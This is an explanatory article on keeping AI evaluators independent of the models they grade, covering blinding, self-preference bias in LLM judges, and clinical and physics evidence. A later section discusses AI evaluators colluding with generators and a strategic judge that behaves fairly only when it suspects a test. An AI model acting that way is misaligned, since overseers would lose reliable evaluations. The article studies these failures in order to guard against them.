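# Keeping evaluators independent of the AI systems they judge

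## What an evaluator is and three ways it can depend on what it judges

Evaluating an AI system means judging its outputs against some standard. Some outputs can be checked automatically, such as a program that can be run against tests. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen advises developers to use automatic checks wherever the task allows. Medical advice and essays can't be checked this way because a good answer can take many forms, so some kind of reader has to judge them. That reader is called the evaluator, and the AI system whose outputs it judges is called the generator.

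Suppose a company trains a new model to answer medical questions from the public. It has another of its own models, a sister of the first, grade the answers, and the grading instructions mention that the launch is next week. The new model is the generator and the sister is the evaluator. Most people would feel uneasy about the grades, but the unease has several separate causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

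### Who gives the verdict, and in what form

The oldest kind of evaluator is a person, such as a physician reading medical answers or a member of the public choosing between two chatbot replies. People are slow and expensive. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a set of health consultations for use in Japan, budgeted about 80 hours of physicians' time for 80 cases. It then tested 18 models, collecting three answers from each model to each consultation. A language model gave the roughly 55,000 verdicts needed to check these answers against the consultations' criteria, which numbered 1,022 in total.

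A large language model (LLM) in that role is an LLM judge. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, defines the practice as using LLMs as graders in place of humans. Such a judge needs no special training. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says its prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more candidate answers and the criteria. The prompt may also include a reference answer, meaning one already accepted as good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

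A reward model, the third kind of evaluator, gets its criteria from training instead of from a prompt. Developers collect questions (q), each with an answer that people preferred (a⁺) and one that they rejected (a⁻). They then adjust the model so that its score R comes out higher for the preferred answer. As Sun and colleagues set it out, a common method is to minimise the average of

−log σ( R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) )

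where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. A reward model usually returns a bare number with no explanation, and whatever tastes or mistakes the training preferences contained are now its criteria.

All three kinds can score a single answer, compare two, or rank a whole set. Scoring often relies on a rubric, a written statement of what an answer must contain or avoid to earn marks. In HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that Hisada and colleagues adapted, physicians wrote each conversation's rubric as a list of criteria, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible positive points. An answer that earns 14 of 20 possible positive points but loses 4 for a dangerous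 error scores 0.5.

Comparison is a simpler task for the evaluator, who only has to say which of two answers is better. Leaderboards commonly turn many such votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes. The model assigns each generator one hidden skill number, estimated from its wins and losses. On the usual scale, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead therefore gives an expected win rate of 64%, the figure that *RSI Arena* (2026) reports for two models whose answers do not differ in style.

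### Where the verdicts go

The best-known leaderboard of this sort is Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote, and votes cast while the names are showing do not count towards the official rankings. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames. The site, then called LMArena, told its voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

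Verdicts also drive training directly. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, a reward model or other evaluator scores them, and training shifts the generator towards whatever scored well. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that this is the same task as measuring quality for a report, since both score the quality of generated text. But research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other, and Gehrmann finds the two fields repeating the same mistakes. A bad score has a different effect in training, where it changes the generator instead of misleading a leaderboard's readers.

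Developers also publish verdicts as evidence when they release a model. In its July 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a release and describes the tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioral audit. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a slight regression on the same kind of audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes how an investigator model puts the model under test through 2,300 sessions of simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

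After release, evaluators monitor the system. Huyen notes that many teams place an AI judge between the generator and the user, so users see only responses that pass. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic lists automated monitoring of internal use among the evidence and includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude.

### How models come to be related

Developers build few models from scratch. A base model is the one a developer builds on, and it has usually been through a long first round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Distillation is training a student model on answers written by a teacher model.

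*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes medical models made using all of these. The team started from several existing models, including Apertus-70B, and fine-tuned them on more than half a million medical examples with answers generated by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model built on Apertus-70B is therefore related to Apertus through its weights and to gpt-oss-120b through its training data.

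A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. Google's Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and MedGemma are one family. It is hard to find a judge that is unrelated to the models being judged. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues chose Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B as judges from outside the teacher's family, but the Gemma judge was related to two of the models it compared. Their third judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, uses the teacher's chat format. They therefore reported each judge's verdicts separately, and in one case the choice of judge decided the result. The fine-tuned version of EuroLLM-9B, compared with the version it started from, won 34.2% of the time under Qwen, 50.5% under Gemma and 70.7% under Muse-Glimmer. The judges differ in many ways besides family, so these figures do not show that being related caused the spread.

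### Three kinds of independence

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the work of an LLM judge as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing being judged, C is the context that comes with it (mostly instructions), P is the judging model and E is the verdict. This simple formula helps locate what is wrong with the sister model's grades.

Independence of information means that the evaluator knows nothing about the output's source, use or sponsor that could sway the verdict without bearing on the criteria. The launch date in C breaks this independence because it has nothing to do with whether an answer gives the right dose. The remedy is blinding, which means withholding such facts. Arena blinds its voters by hiding the models' names. Hisada and colleagues blinded the physicians who checked their rubrics, who could not see whether a criterion came from a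 machine translation, a language model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. A blinded evaluator still needs the facts that bear on the criteria. For example, a grader of advice on chest pain has to know which country the patient is in, because the right emergency number depends on it.

Independence of origin means that the evaluator shares no base model, training data or developer with the generator. Choosing a sister model as the evaluator breaks this independence, and deleting the launch date from the instructions doesn't fix this, because the flaw lies in P. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the evaluator and the generator at least had different developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of the machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, that Google Search shows for medical questions.

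Independence of objective means that the evaluator is not rewarded for the same thing as the generator. The example doesn't specify whether the two models share an objective, though sister models often go through similar training. Suppose the company trained both against one reward model that happens to favour calm, reassuring answers. The generator has learned to reassure, and the grader has learned to treat reassurance as quality, so the grader gives a high mark to an answer that reassures someone it should have sent to hospital. This flaw also lies in P, but the models don't have to be related to share it, because two unrelated developers could train on scores from the same reward model.

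People can fail in the same ways:

| Flaw in the example | Independence it breaks | The same flaw in a human grader |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions mention next week's launch | Information | A physician hears that the company needs good marks by Friday |
| The grader is a sister model | Origin | A physician on the company's staff wrote some of the training answers |
| One reward model trained both | Objective | A physician's bonus depends on the user ratings that the generator was trained to raise |

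### Bias and shared error

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as the sister model adding half a point to every answer it attributes to the company. The best-known case is self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Because the error is consistent, an experimenter can measure it by changing the name on an answer and comparing the scores.

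An evaluator can also share an error with the model it judges. Suppose the new model writes that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy when it is not. The sister model learned from the same texts, has the same gap in its knowledge, and marks the answer correct. It would also accept the same mistake in a rival's answer, so this is not favouritism.

Blinding can reduce the bias to the extent that the bias depends on knowing whose answer it is or what the grade will affect. It cannot correct the shared error, because nothing in the instructions caused it. A grader that is wrong about pharmacology will still be wrong when the company's name is hidden. Making the grader more consistent does not help either. Huyen cites an experiment in which worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, and repeats the experimenters' warning that a consistent judge may make the same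 mistakes every time.

A judge from another developer should share fewer errors with the generator, but it will probably still share some. Gehrmann had several LLMs decide, yes or no, whether the claims in a summary were attributable to the article it summarised. Their accuracy against human labels was between 70% and 74%. Two judges that were each right 72% of the time and made errors independently would agree on about 60% of the summaries, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. Some of the apparent errors may be noise in the human labels, since the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, Gehrmann reads the 89% agreement as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text.

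### Independence is not accuracy

An evaluator can be independent of the system it judges and still be inaccurate. A coin toss is an extreme example, but milder cases are common. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to check medical training data written by OpenAI's model. The two models found three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented content). The sample is tiny, but that detection rate is too low for medical review, even from a reviewer with no ties to the developer.

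A dependent evaluator can also be the most accurate one available. Of the nine grader set-ups that Hisada and colleagues tried, Qwen3.8-27B agreed best with the physicians' final verdicts, scoring 0.851 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two physicians working separately reached only 0.756 with each other, although the comparison favours the model because the final verdicts had been through a further round of review that removed individual slips. Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the 18 models under test, so it graded its own answers and those of related models, which made it a dependent evaluator by the definitions above. The 0.851 does not show how it grades those answers, because the physicians had marked answers from a commercial model and Qwen3.8-27B is an open one.

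Independence also can't fix a bad rubric. One of the consultations concerned acute chest pain, and the machine-translated rubric still required the Brazilian emergency numbers from the original. All 54 answers failed that criterion, but 48 passed when the Japanese number was substituted. A grader with no connection to any of the 18 models would also have failed all 54 if it had applied the translated rubric faithfully.

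## Why keep an evaluator ignorant and separate

Hiding a model's name from its evaluator takes work, and insisting on an unrelated evaluator can rule out the most accurate one available. There are two main reasons to accept these drawbacks. First, medical researchers and physicists have long withheld information from the people who judge their results, and medical researchers have measured what happens when the judges have that information. Second, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued that AI systems assigned to check one another need not collude if people arrange them well.

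### Two assessors for the same patients

In a randomised clinical trial, chance decides which patients receive a new treatment and which receive the control, usually a placebo or standard care. An assessor then judges how each patient has done. Death needs little interpretation, but whether a wound has healed or chest pain has eased is partly a matter of opinion. An assessor who knows that a patient received the promising new treatment may judge the result more favourably, so many trials blind their assessors to the treatment.

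The most direct test of blinding has blinded and non-blinded assessors judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, searched for trials that had done this with a yes-or-no outcome, and found 21 with usable results, covering 4,391 patients. They calculated each treatment's effect twice, once from each set of verdicts. Their measure was the odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds of failure among control patients. A value below 1 favours the treatment. They then compared the two results:

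ratio of odds ratios = OR(non-blinded) / OR(blinded)

A ratio below 1 means that the assessors who knew the treatments reported a larger benefit. The pooled ratio was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. At that ratio, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 under blinded assessment would appear to have one of about 0.51 under non-blinded assessment. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the non-blinded assessors did not report a larger benefit.

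Very few verdicts caused the bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the exaggeration. To see why so few are enough, suppose that 100 patients receive the treatment and 100 the control, and that blinded assessors count 40 failures in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. If an assessor who knows the treatments counts six of the 40 treated failures as successes, changing six of the 200 verdicts, the odds ratio drops to (34/66) / (50/50), or 0.52, which exaggerates the effect by 23%.

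The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge, which can agree with physicians on 97% of answers and still bias a comparison between two models if most of its disagreements favour the same one. An evaluator can also be lenient to both sides and still favour one. The non-blinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than their blinded colleagues in the control groups, but 35% fewer in the treated groups.

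Other kinds of outcome show a similar pattern. For graded scales, such as severity scores, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that non-blinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by an average of 27% in seven trials of the usual design that recorded how long patients went before some event.

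In four trials of treatment for an eye infection, however, the non-blinded assessors appeared to favour the control group, though the interval for these trials just includes no bias. Both groups received the same drug, the experimental group by mouth and the control group into a vein, and the assessors presumably expected the pill to be weaker. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge who knows which model is which will favour the newest one, or correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. According to the 2012 review, its 36% average exaggeration shouldn't be used as a correction factor either, because assessors' biases vary unpredictably from trial to trial.

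These comparisons are imperfect. In one trial, for example, the blinded assessors judged photographs while a clinician examined the patients in person. Every trial in the 2012 review had at least one possible confounder of this kind, although none clearly affected the result. The reviewers also blinded the colleagues who rated each trial's weaknesses, by first blanking out any text or tables in the trial reports that compared the two kinds of assessor.

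### A larger study that found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of the same kind of treatment, for a total of 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials that used blinding with trials that did not. The comparison for assessors of subjective outcomes covered 397 trials and gave a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, which means that trials without blinded assessors did not exaggerate treatment effects on average.

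If assessors' hopes bias their verdicts, the ratio should also fall as outcomes become more subjective. Instead, it rose slightly, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, though the intervals were wide. The result surprised the researchers, who included Hróbjartsson.

Two later reviews pooled these studies and mostly found that trials without blinding exaggerated effects. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) covered 47 studies and judged the effect of blinding modest. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 and rated the evidence on blinding assessors of subjective outcomes as high certainty.

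| What the researchers compared | Source | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of assessor in the same trials (21 trials) | Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Two kinds of assessor in the same trials (83 trials) | Pitre and colleagues | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Blinded trials with other, unblinded trials (397 trials) | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
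| Blinded trials with other, unblinded trials (1,579 trials) | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Blinded and unblinded assessment of subjective outcomes | Wang and colleagues | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

Pitre and colleagues also give a figure of 1.04 for comparisons that adjust for other flaws in the trials. This figure rests on a single study of 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, so it does not appear to be a second null result.

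MetaBLIND and the paired comparisons can differ because only the paired comparisons hold the patients and the treatment fixed. When one trial uses both kinds of assessor, a gap between their verdicts most likely comes from the assessors. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many other ways. Trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they follow the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose that knowing the treatment multiplies the odds ratio by 0.8 and that everyday conditions multiply it by 1.25. These effects cancel out, so the comparison would show no difference even though the assessors were biased.

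Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility, but they expect confounding to work more often in the opposite direction, because unblinded trials tend to have other flaws that inflate their results. They also note that misclassifying which trials were blind would make a real difference look smaller, as would assessors working out the treatment partway through. The choice of trials matters too, because each meta-analysis had to contain both blinded and unblinded trials, which would exclude any field where everyone considers blinding essential.

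The paired comparisons have their own selection problem, because few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be ones where researchers already suspected a problem. The two results, 0.64 and 1.01, are also closer than they look. Both intervals include the ratios from 0.86 to 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be consistent with either study.

The effect probably depends on the field as well. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* cites one study in which local investigators overestimated tumour response by 17.5% and two that found no overestimation. One possible reason is that cancer researchers measure tumours on scans by fixed rules, which leave less room for opinion. Rubrics with specific criteria might protect an AI evaluation in the same way.

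The paired comparisons are more relevant to someone setting up an evaluation because they test whether the same case gets a different verdict when the assessor knows more. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to expect a large effect everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible, and it is much easier to delete a model's name than to disguise a surgical scar.

### Blind analysis in physics

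Physicists mostly read their results from instruments, but they still choose which data to keep, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes, and their hopes can influence those choices. Richard Feynman described how, after Robert Millikan published his value for the charge of the electron, physicists whose numbers were too far above Millikan's looked for a reason they might be wrong, while those whose numbers were closer didn't look so hard. A developer who re-checks the grading code only when the new model scores badly is doing the same thing.

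Blind analysis means completing the analysis without seeing the answer. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, traces an early example to Frank Dunnington, who measured a property of the electron that depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington had a machinist pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when the analysis was complete. The later KTeV experiment did this with software, which displayed

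hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The constant C and the sign were both random and secret, so the researchers could see how stable their result was under different choices, but not whether a choice moved it towards the value they expected.

*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) describes two layers of blinding in Fermilab's muon experiment. The detectors' clock nominally ran at 40 MHz, but the experimenters shifted it to an undisclosed value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. This shift of 25 to 75 parts per million was roughly 200 to 600 times the experiment's final precision of 127 parts per billion. Five teams then analysed the data, each with its own secret offset, so no team could drift towards another's answer. The teams could not compare answers until they moved to a common secret offset, which they did only after every team had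 finished and others had reviewed the work. The same reasoning favours hiding evaluators' verdicts from one another until all have judged.

The evidence that physicists need this protection is weaker than the evidence from medicine. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recounts that Luis Alvarez suggested blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, and that the group published no further results on them. Neither case proves that expectations distorted a measurement.

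Golub (2023) argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that the drawbacks of blinding outweigh its doubtful benefit. Golub notes that large historical shifts in measured values coincided with large improvements in accuracy, so a change of technique could explain the shifts. Blinding can also make errors harder to find. The KTeV researchers had to reveal the secret sign early because they couldn't otherwise evaluate their uncertainties fully.

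Golub's most striking example is a search for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had indicated that the decay was extremely rare, so the team concentrated on reducing background noise. When its members heard that another laboratory had seen a signal about a hundred times stronger than the earlier experiment's limit, they looked in the right place and found the signal, which they could have seen on the first day. Golub counts this as a drawback of blinding, but the team's expectation from the earlier result had also kept it from looking.

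Blind evaluation of AI systems can also miss surprises. A grader who doesn't know that two answers came from the same model can't notice that the model contradicted itself. The remedy is to record the blind verdicts first, then let someone who knows which model wrote each answer examine the outputs, and keep any findings separate from the scores.

### Evaluators that could make a deal

Nobody in these cases has to be plotting anything. Drexler considers AI systems that might be. People may one day need answers from systems too capable for them to check, and could ask other equally capable systems to do the checking. A common objection is that the systems would collude, each covering for the others' deceptions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which Drexler adapted in part from the earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, answers that collusion depends on conditions that people can control:

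| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can ruin the scheme |
| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, for example with different histories or opposed objectives |
| Any two actors can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
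| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can barely observe |
| Common knowledge of these conditions | No shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter |

Something is common knowledge when each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This matters because a party that is unsure what its partner expects takes a risk by keeping to the deal.

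Drexler argues that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Several different systems proposing answers, with different critics to attack them, should produce better answers than one system alone. Any honest critic might also expose a deception. If each of five critics independently had a 30% chance of exposing it, the chance that none would is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the five are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 70%. Designers can also keep a model fixed while it works through a series of problems, so that it decides each one with no memory of the last.

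A judge and a generator could collude without discussing it. Similarly, two professors who mark each other's students may both become more generous as each notices the other's generous grades. If the university removes the students' names and mixes in exam papers from many classes, neither professor can tell which papers belong to the other's students.

A simple model from the theory of repeated games makes the point more exact. Suppose that an evaluator can do a generator a favour by passing a bad answer. The favour costs the evaluator c, perhaps through the risk that an auditor will notice, and a return favour would be worth b. Let q be the probability that the answer really comes from the evaluator's partner and that the partner later repays the favour. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, discount benefits that arrive later. The favour is worthwhile only if

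δ × q × b > c

Suppose c = 1, b = 3 and δ = 0.9. If an evaluator knows the answer is its partner's and is sure the partner will return the favor, q = 1. Then δqb is 2.7, which is greater than c, so the deal is worthwhile. If the answer is equally likely to have come from any of four generators, only one of which is a partner, q falls to 0.25 and δqb falls to 0.675, so the deal is no longer worthwhile. Hiding the evaluator's identity from the generator also lowers q, because the partner can't tell which evaluator to favor in return.

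An evaluator that doesn't know what the developer will do with a score can't be sure whether raising or lowering it would help the model being judged. A high score for answering medical questions might help the model reach the public, but a high score on a test of hacking skill might lead the developer to restrict it. If the evaluator doesn't know the model's identity or the purpose of the test, there is also little basis for common knowledge of a deal between them.

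Drexler gives the conditions, including limited communication and missing knowledge of the wider circumstances, and observes that designers often leave such knowledge out when they train systems for particular tasks. Applying this to a judge that doesn't know whose answer it is reading goes beyond Drexler's argument, as does the inequality above. Both also depend on the blinding working. Every evaluation leaves one channel open between generator and evaluator, the answer itself, and a generator could in principle put a recognisable phrase in it.

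### Objections to the argument

Critics reply that very capable systems could coordinate without communicating. Each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate whenever it judged them likely enough to do the same. The critics doubt that people could keep much cleverer systems from noticing when they would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another. Giving the systems opposed objectives may not prevent cooperation, since each could still achieve more through a bargain than by being switched off. Only exactly opposite goals would leave them nothing to bargain over, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

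Drexler disputes the objection's assumption that advanced AI must take the form of agents with aims of their own. A system can answer questions extremely well without wanting anything from the systems that check its answers. But the safeguards are supposed to work even if some systems do have such aims, so the objection still matters.

Some people accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but not for small ones. They think collusion becomes nearly certain in an unrestricted contest between two systems as their abilities grow. This is a concern for ordinary practice, where a single LLM judge often evaluates a single generator. That arrangement has the fewest possible actors, and the two are also similar if they come from the same developer.

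Copies are harder to keep independent, because the same reasoning can lead two of them to the same decision without any messages. Hiding names doesn't help much either. If all four generators in the example above are copies of the evaluator and would all repay a favour, q is still 1 however well the developer hides their names. Drexler accepts that for some purposes designers must treat several copies as a single source of information, and suggests using different systems for different roles. Restricting communication can still stop copies from coordinating on anything that depends on new information, but it isn't enough by itself, so the evaluator also needs a different origin from the systems it judges.

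Even unrelated models share much of their knowledge because developers train them on much of the same public text, including descriptions of how companies evaluate models. A judge that receives two unnamed answers and a rubric may well infer that it is taking part in a comparison and guess what usually happens next, even if nobody tells it the purpose.

Drexler replies to such objections that the argument claims only that some workable arrangement exists, while the opposing view is that capable systems will inevitably collude under every arrangement. Describing a badly designed group that would collude therefore doesn't refute Drexler. This logic is right, and it puts the burden on anyone who dismisses the whole approach. But an evaluation team has to rely on one particular arrangement, and it can know that a safe one exists without knowing whether it has built one.

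### Ordinary bias and strategic evaluators

Ordinary bias is enough to explain why the clinical assessors passed too many treated patients; they need not have done so deliberately. Applying this to AI assumes that LLM judges also change their verdicts when they learn whose answer they are reading, and that the criteria are loose enough to allow it. A developer can check this by swapping the names on answers and seeing whether the verdicts change.

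Drexler's argument concerns evaluators that might pursue aims across many cases and give up something now for a later benefit. The clinical evidence gives no reason to think that LLM judges do this. If they did, blinding would have to be stricter. With ordinary bias, a name left visible in one answer out of twenty can distort only about one verdict in twenty. A strategic evaluator could search for such clues and favour only the answers it recognised, where q is close to 1. It could also judge fairly whenever it suspected a test, so swapping the names would not expose its bias.

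## Hiding which model produced the output

The simplest fact to hide from an evaluator is the name of the model that produced the output. Experiments with LLM judges show that a name can change the score given to the same text. Judges also favour their own answers when no name is visible, so hiding names removes only part of the bias.

### What a label does by itself

To measure the effect of a label, an experimenter has to separate it from the effect of the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST did this by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten LLMs the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The selections therefore carried none of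 a model's usual wording or layout.

The same ten models then acted as judges, scoring selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs that combined one of the judge's own selections with another model's, where the judge had given both nearly the same score without labels. They then had the judge score every selection under two descriptions, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The average scores were:

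| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by a little over 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave selections higher scores with the self-label than with the other label. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections 0.28 points higher with the self-label and about the same with the other label. GPT-5.5 scored them 0.34 points lower with the other label and no higher with the self-label. Six judges both raised scores for the self-label and lowered them for the other label. Removing only the self-label would therefore correct Claude's bias but leave GPT-5.5's in place.

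The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals that the ten models had written, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, less than it did for the story ingredients. It raised novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the direction of the effect can depend on the criterion.

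Some ordinary systems reveal who produced the output by design. For example, a developer who asks a model to check and improve "your previous answer" has told the model that it is judging its own work.

### Real names, file names and other labels

The reputation attached to a model's real name can also affect scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write 30 short blog posts and then judge them with no label, the true model's name or a false one. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores and the name "Gemini" tended to lower them, regardless of which model had written the post.

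Claude chose its own posts as the best in 46.7% of votes when no names were shown, 60% when the posts carried its own name, and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts in 45.3% of votes when no names were shown, but only 11.3% when they carried its name. A judge that responds to reputation can therefore rate its own work lower. Names shifted scores for specific qualities such as coherence by at most 12 percentage points, but shifted votes for the best post by up to 50. The study covered only ten topics and three judges, so these sizes are rough, and the names may affect newer models differently.

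A model's name can also reach the judge by accident, through a file name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to score the writing in four documents Popov had written without AI help. Each judge received each document 152 times under each of six file names, such as "Document.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". On average, the names changed scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

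The effect on a single document could be much larger than the average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel out in an average, so a small average effect doesn't guarantee a fair verdict on any one document.

The judges' explanations rarely mention such influences. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six older models pairs of texts, each with a note on its source (for example, that a human or an LLM had written it), and then swapped the notes. For creative writing, the swap changed how often a judge chose the first text by 7 to 45 percentage points, always in favour of the text labelled as human. The explanations mentioned the source in at most about 2% of cases.

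### Judges that favour their own answers without names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding names helped very little, although the experiments above suggest it should help a great deal. The Stanford team took 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked an online medical service and had eight models answer all of them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The team presented the answers in random order without names and instructed the judges not to work out which model had written which.

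Counting how often a judge puts its own answer first would confuse favouritism with quality, because the best model deserves to win. The Stanford team's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, avoids this by comparing different judges' ranks for the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a judge places its own answer higher than the other judges do. Suppose that four models, A to D, answer a question and then rank the four answers:

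| Answer written by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 − 1 = 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 − 1 = 1.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 − 2 = 1.33 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 − 3 = 1.00 |

Judge A ranks its own answer first, but its bias is small because two of the other judges also rank that answer first. Judge D ranks its own answer third and every other judge ranks it last, so D's bias is one place.

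In the Stanford study, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-27B's answers were the weakest of the eight, and it ranked them above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Without the five written grading criteria, the bias was still 1.26 places in a sample of 100 questions. The judges also favoured their own side of simulated conversations with patients, by 0.53 to 0.62 places.

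The team then showed the judges the true source of every answer for 200 of the questions. The bias on those questions fell from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them. Ansari and colleagues conclude that hiding identities addresses very little of the problem.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so Answer Rank Bias measures a judge's disagreement with other models rather than with doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol might deserve some of the extra places it gives itself, if its answers contain correct details that the other judges miss. But the eight judges can't all be right, because the correct ranks of eight answers always average 4.5, and the study's figures imply that the judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4. As a group, they overrated their own answers by about one place. The physicians' review could show which judges did so.

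### Why the two results differ

The KAIST team also tested whether judges favoured their own selections when these were unlabelled. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but the gap fell to 0.003 points once the team adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The KAIST judges therefore responded to labels but showed no general preference for their own unlabelled work. The Stanford judges showed the opposite pattern, with a strong preference for their own unlabelled work and little response to names.

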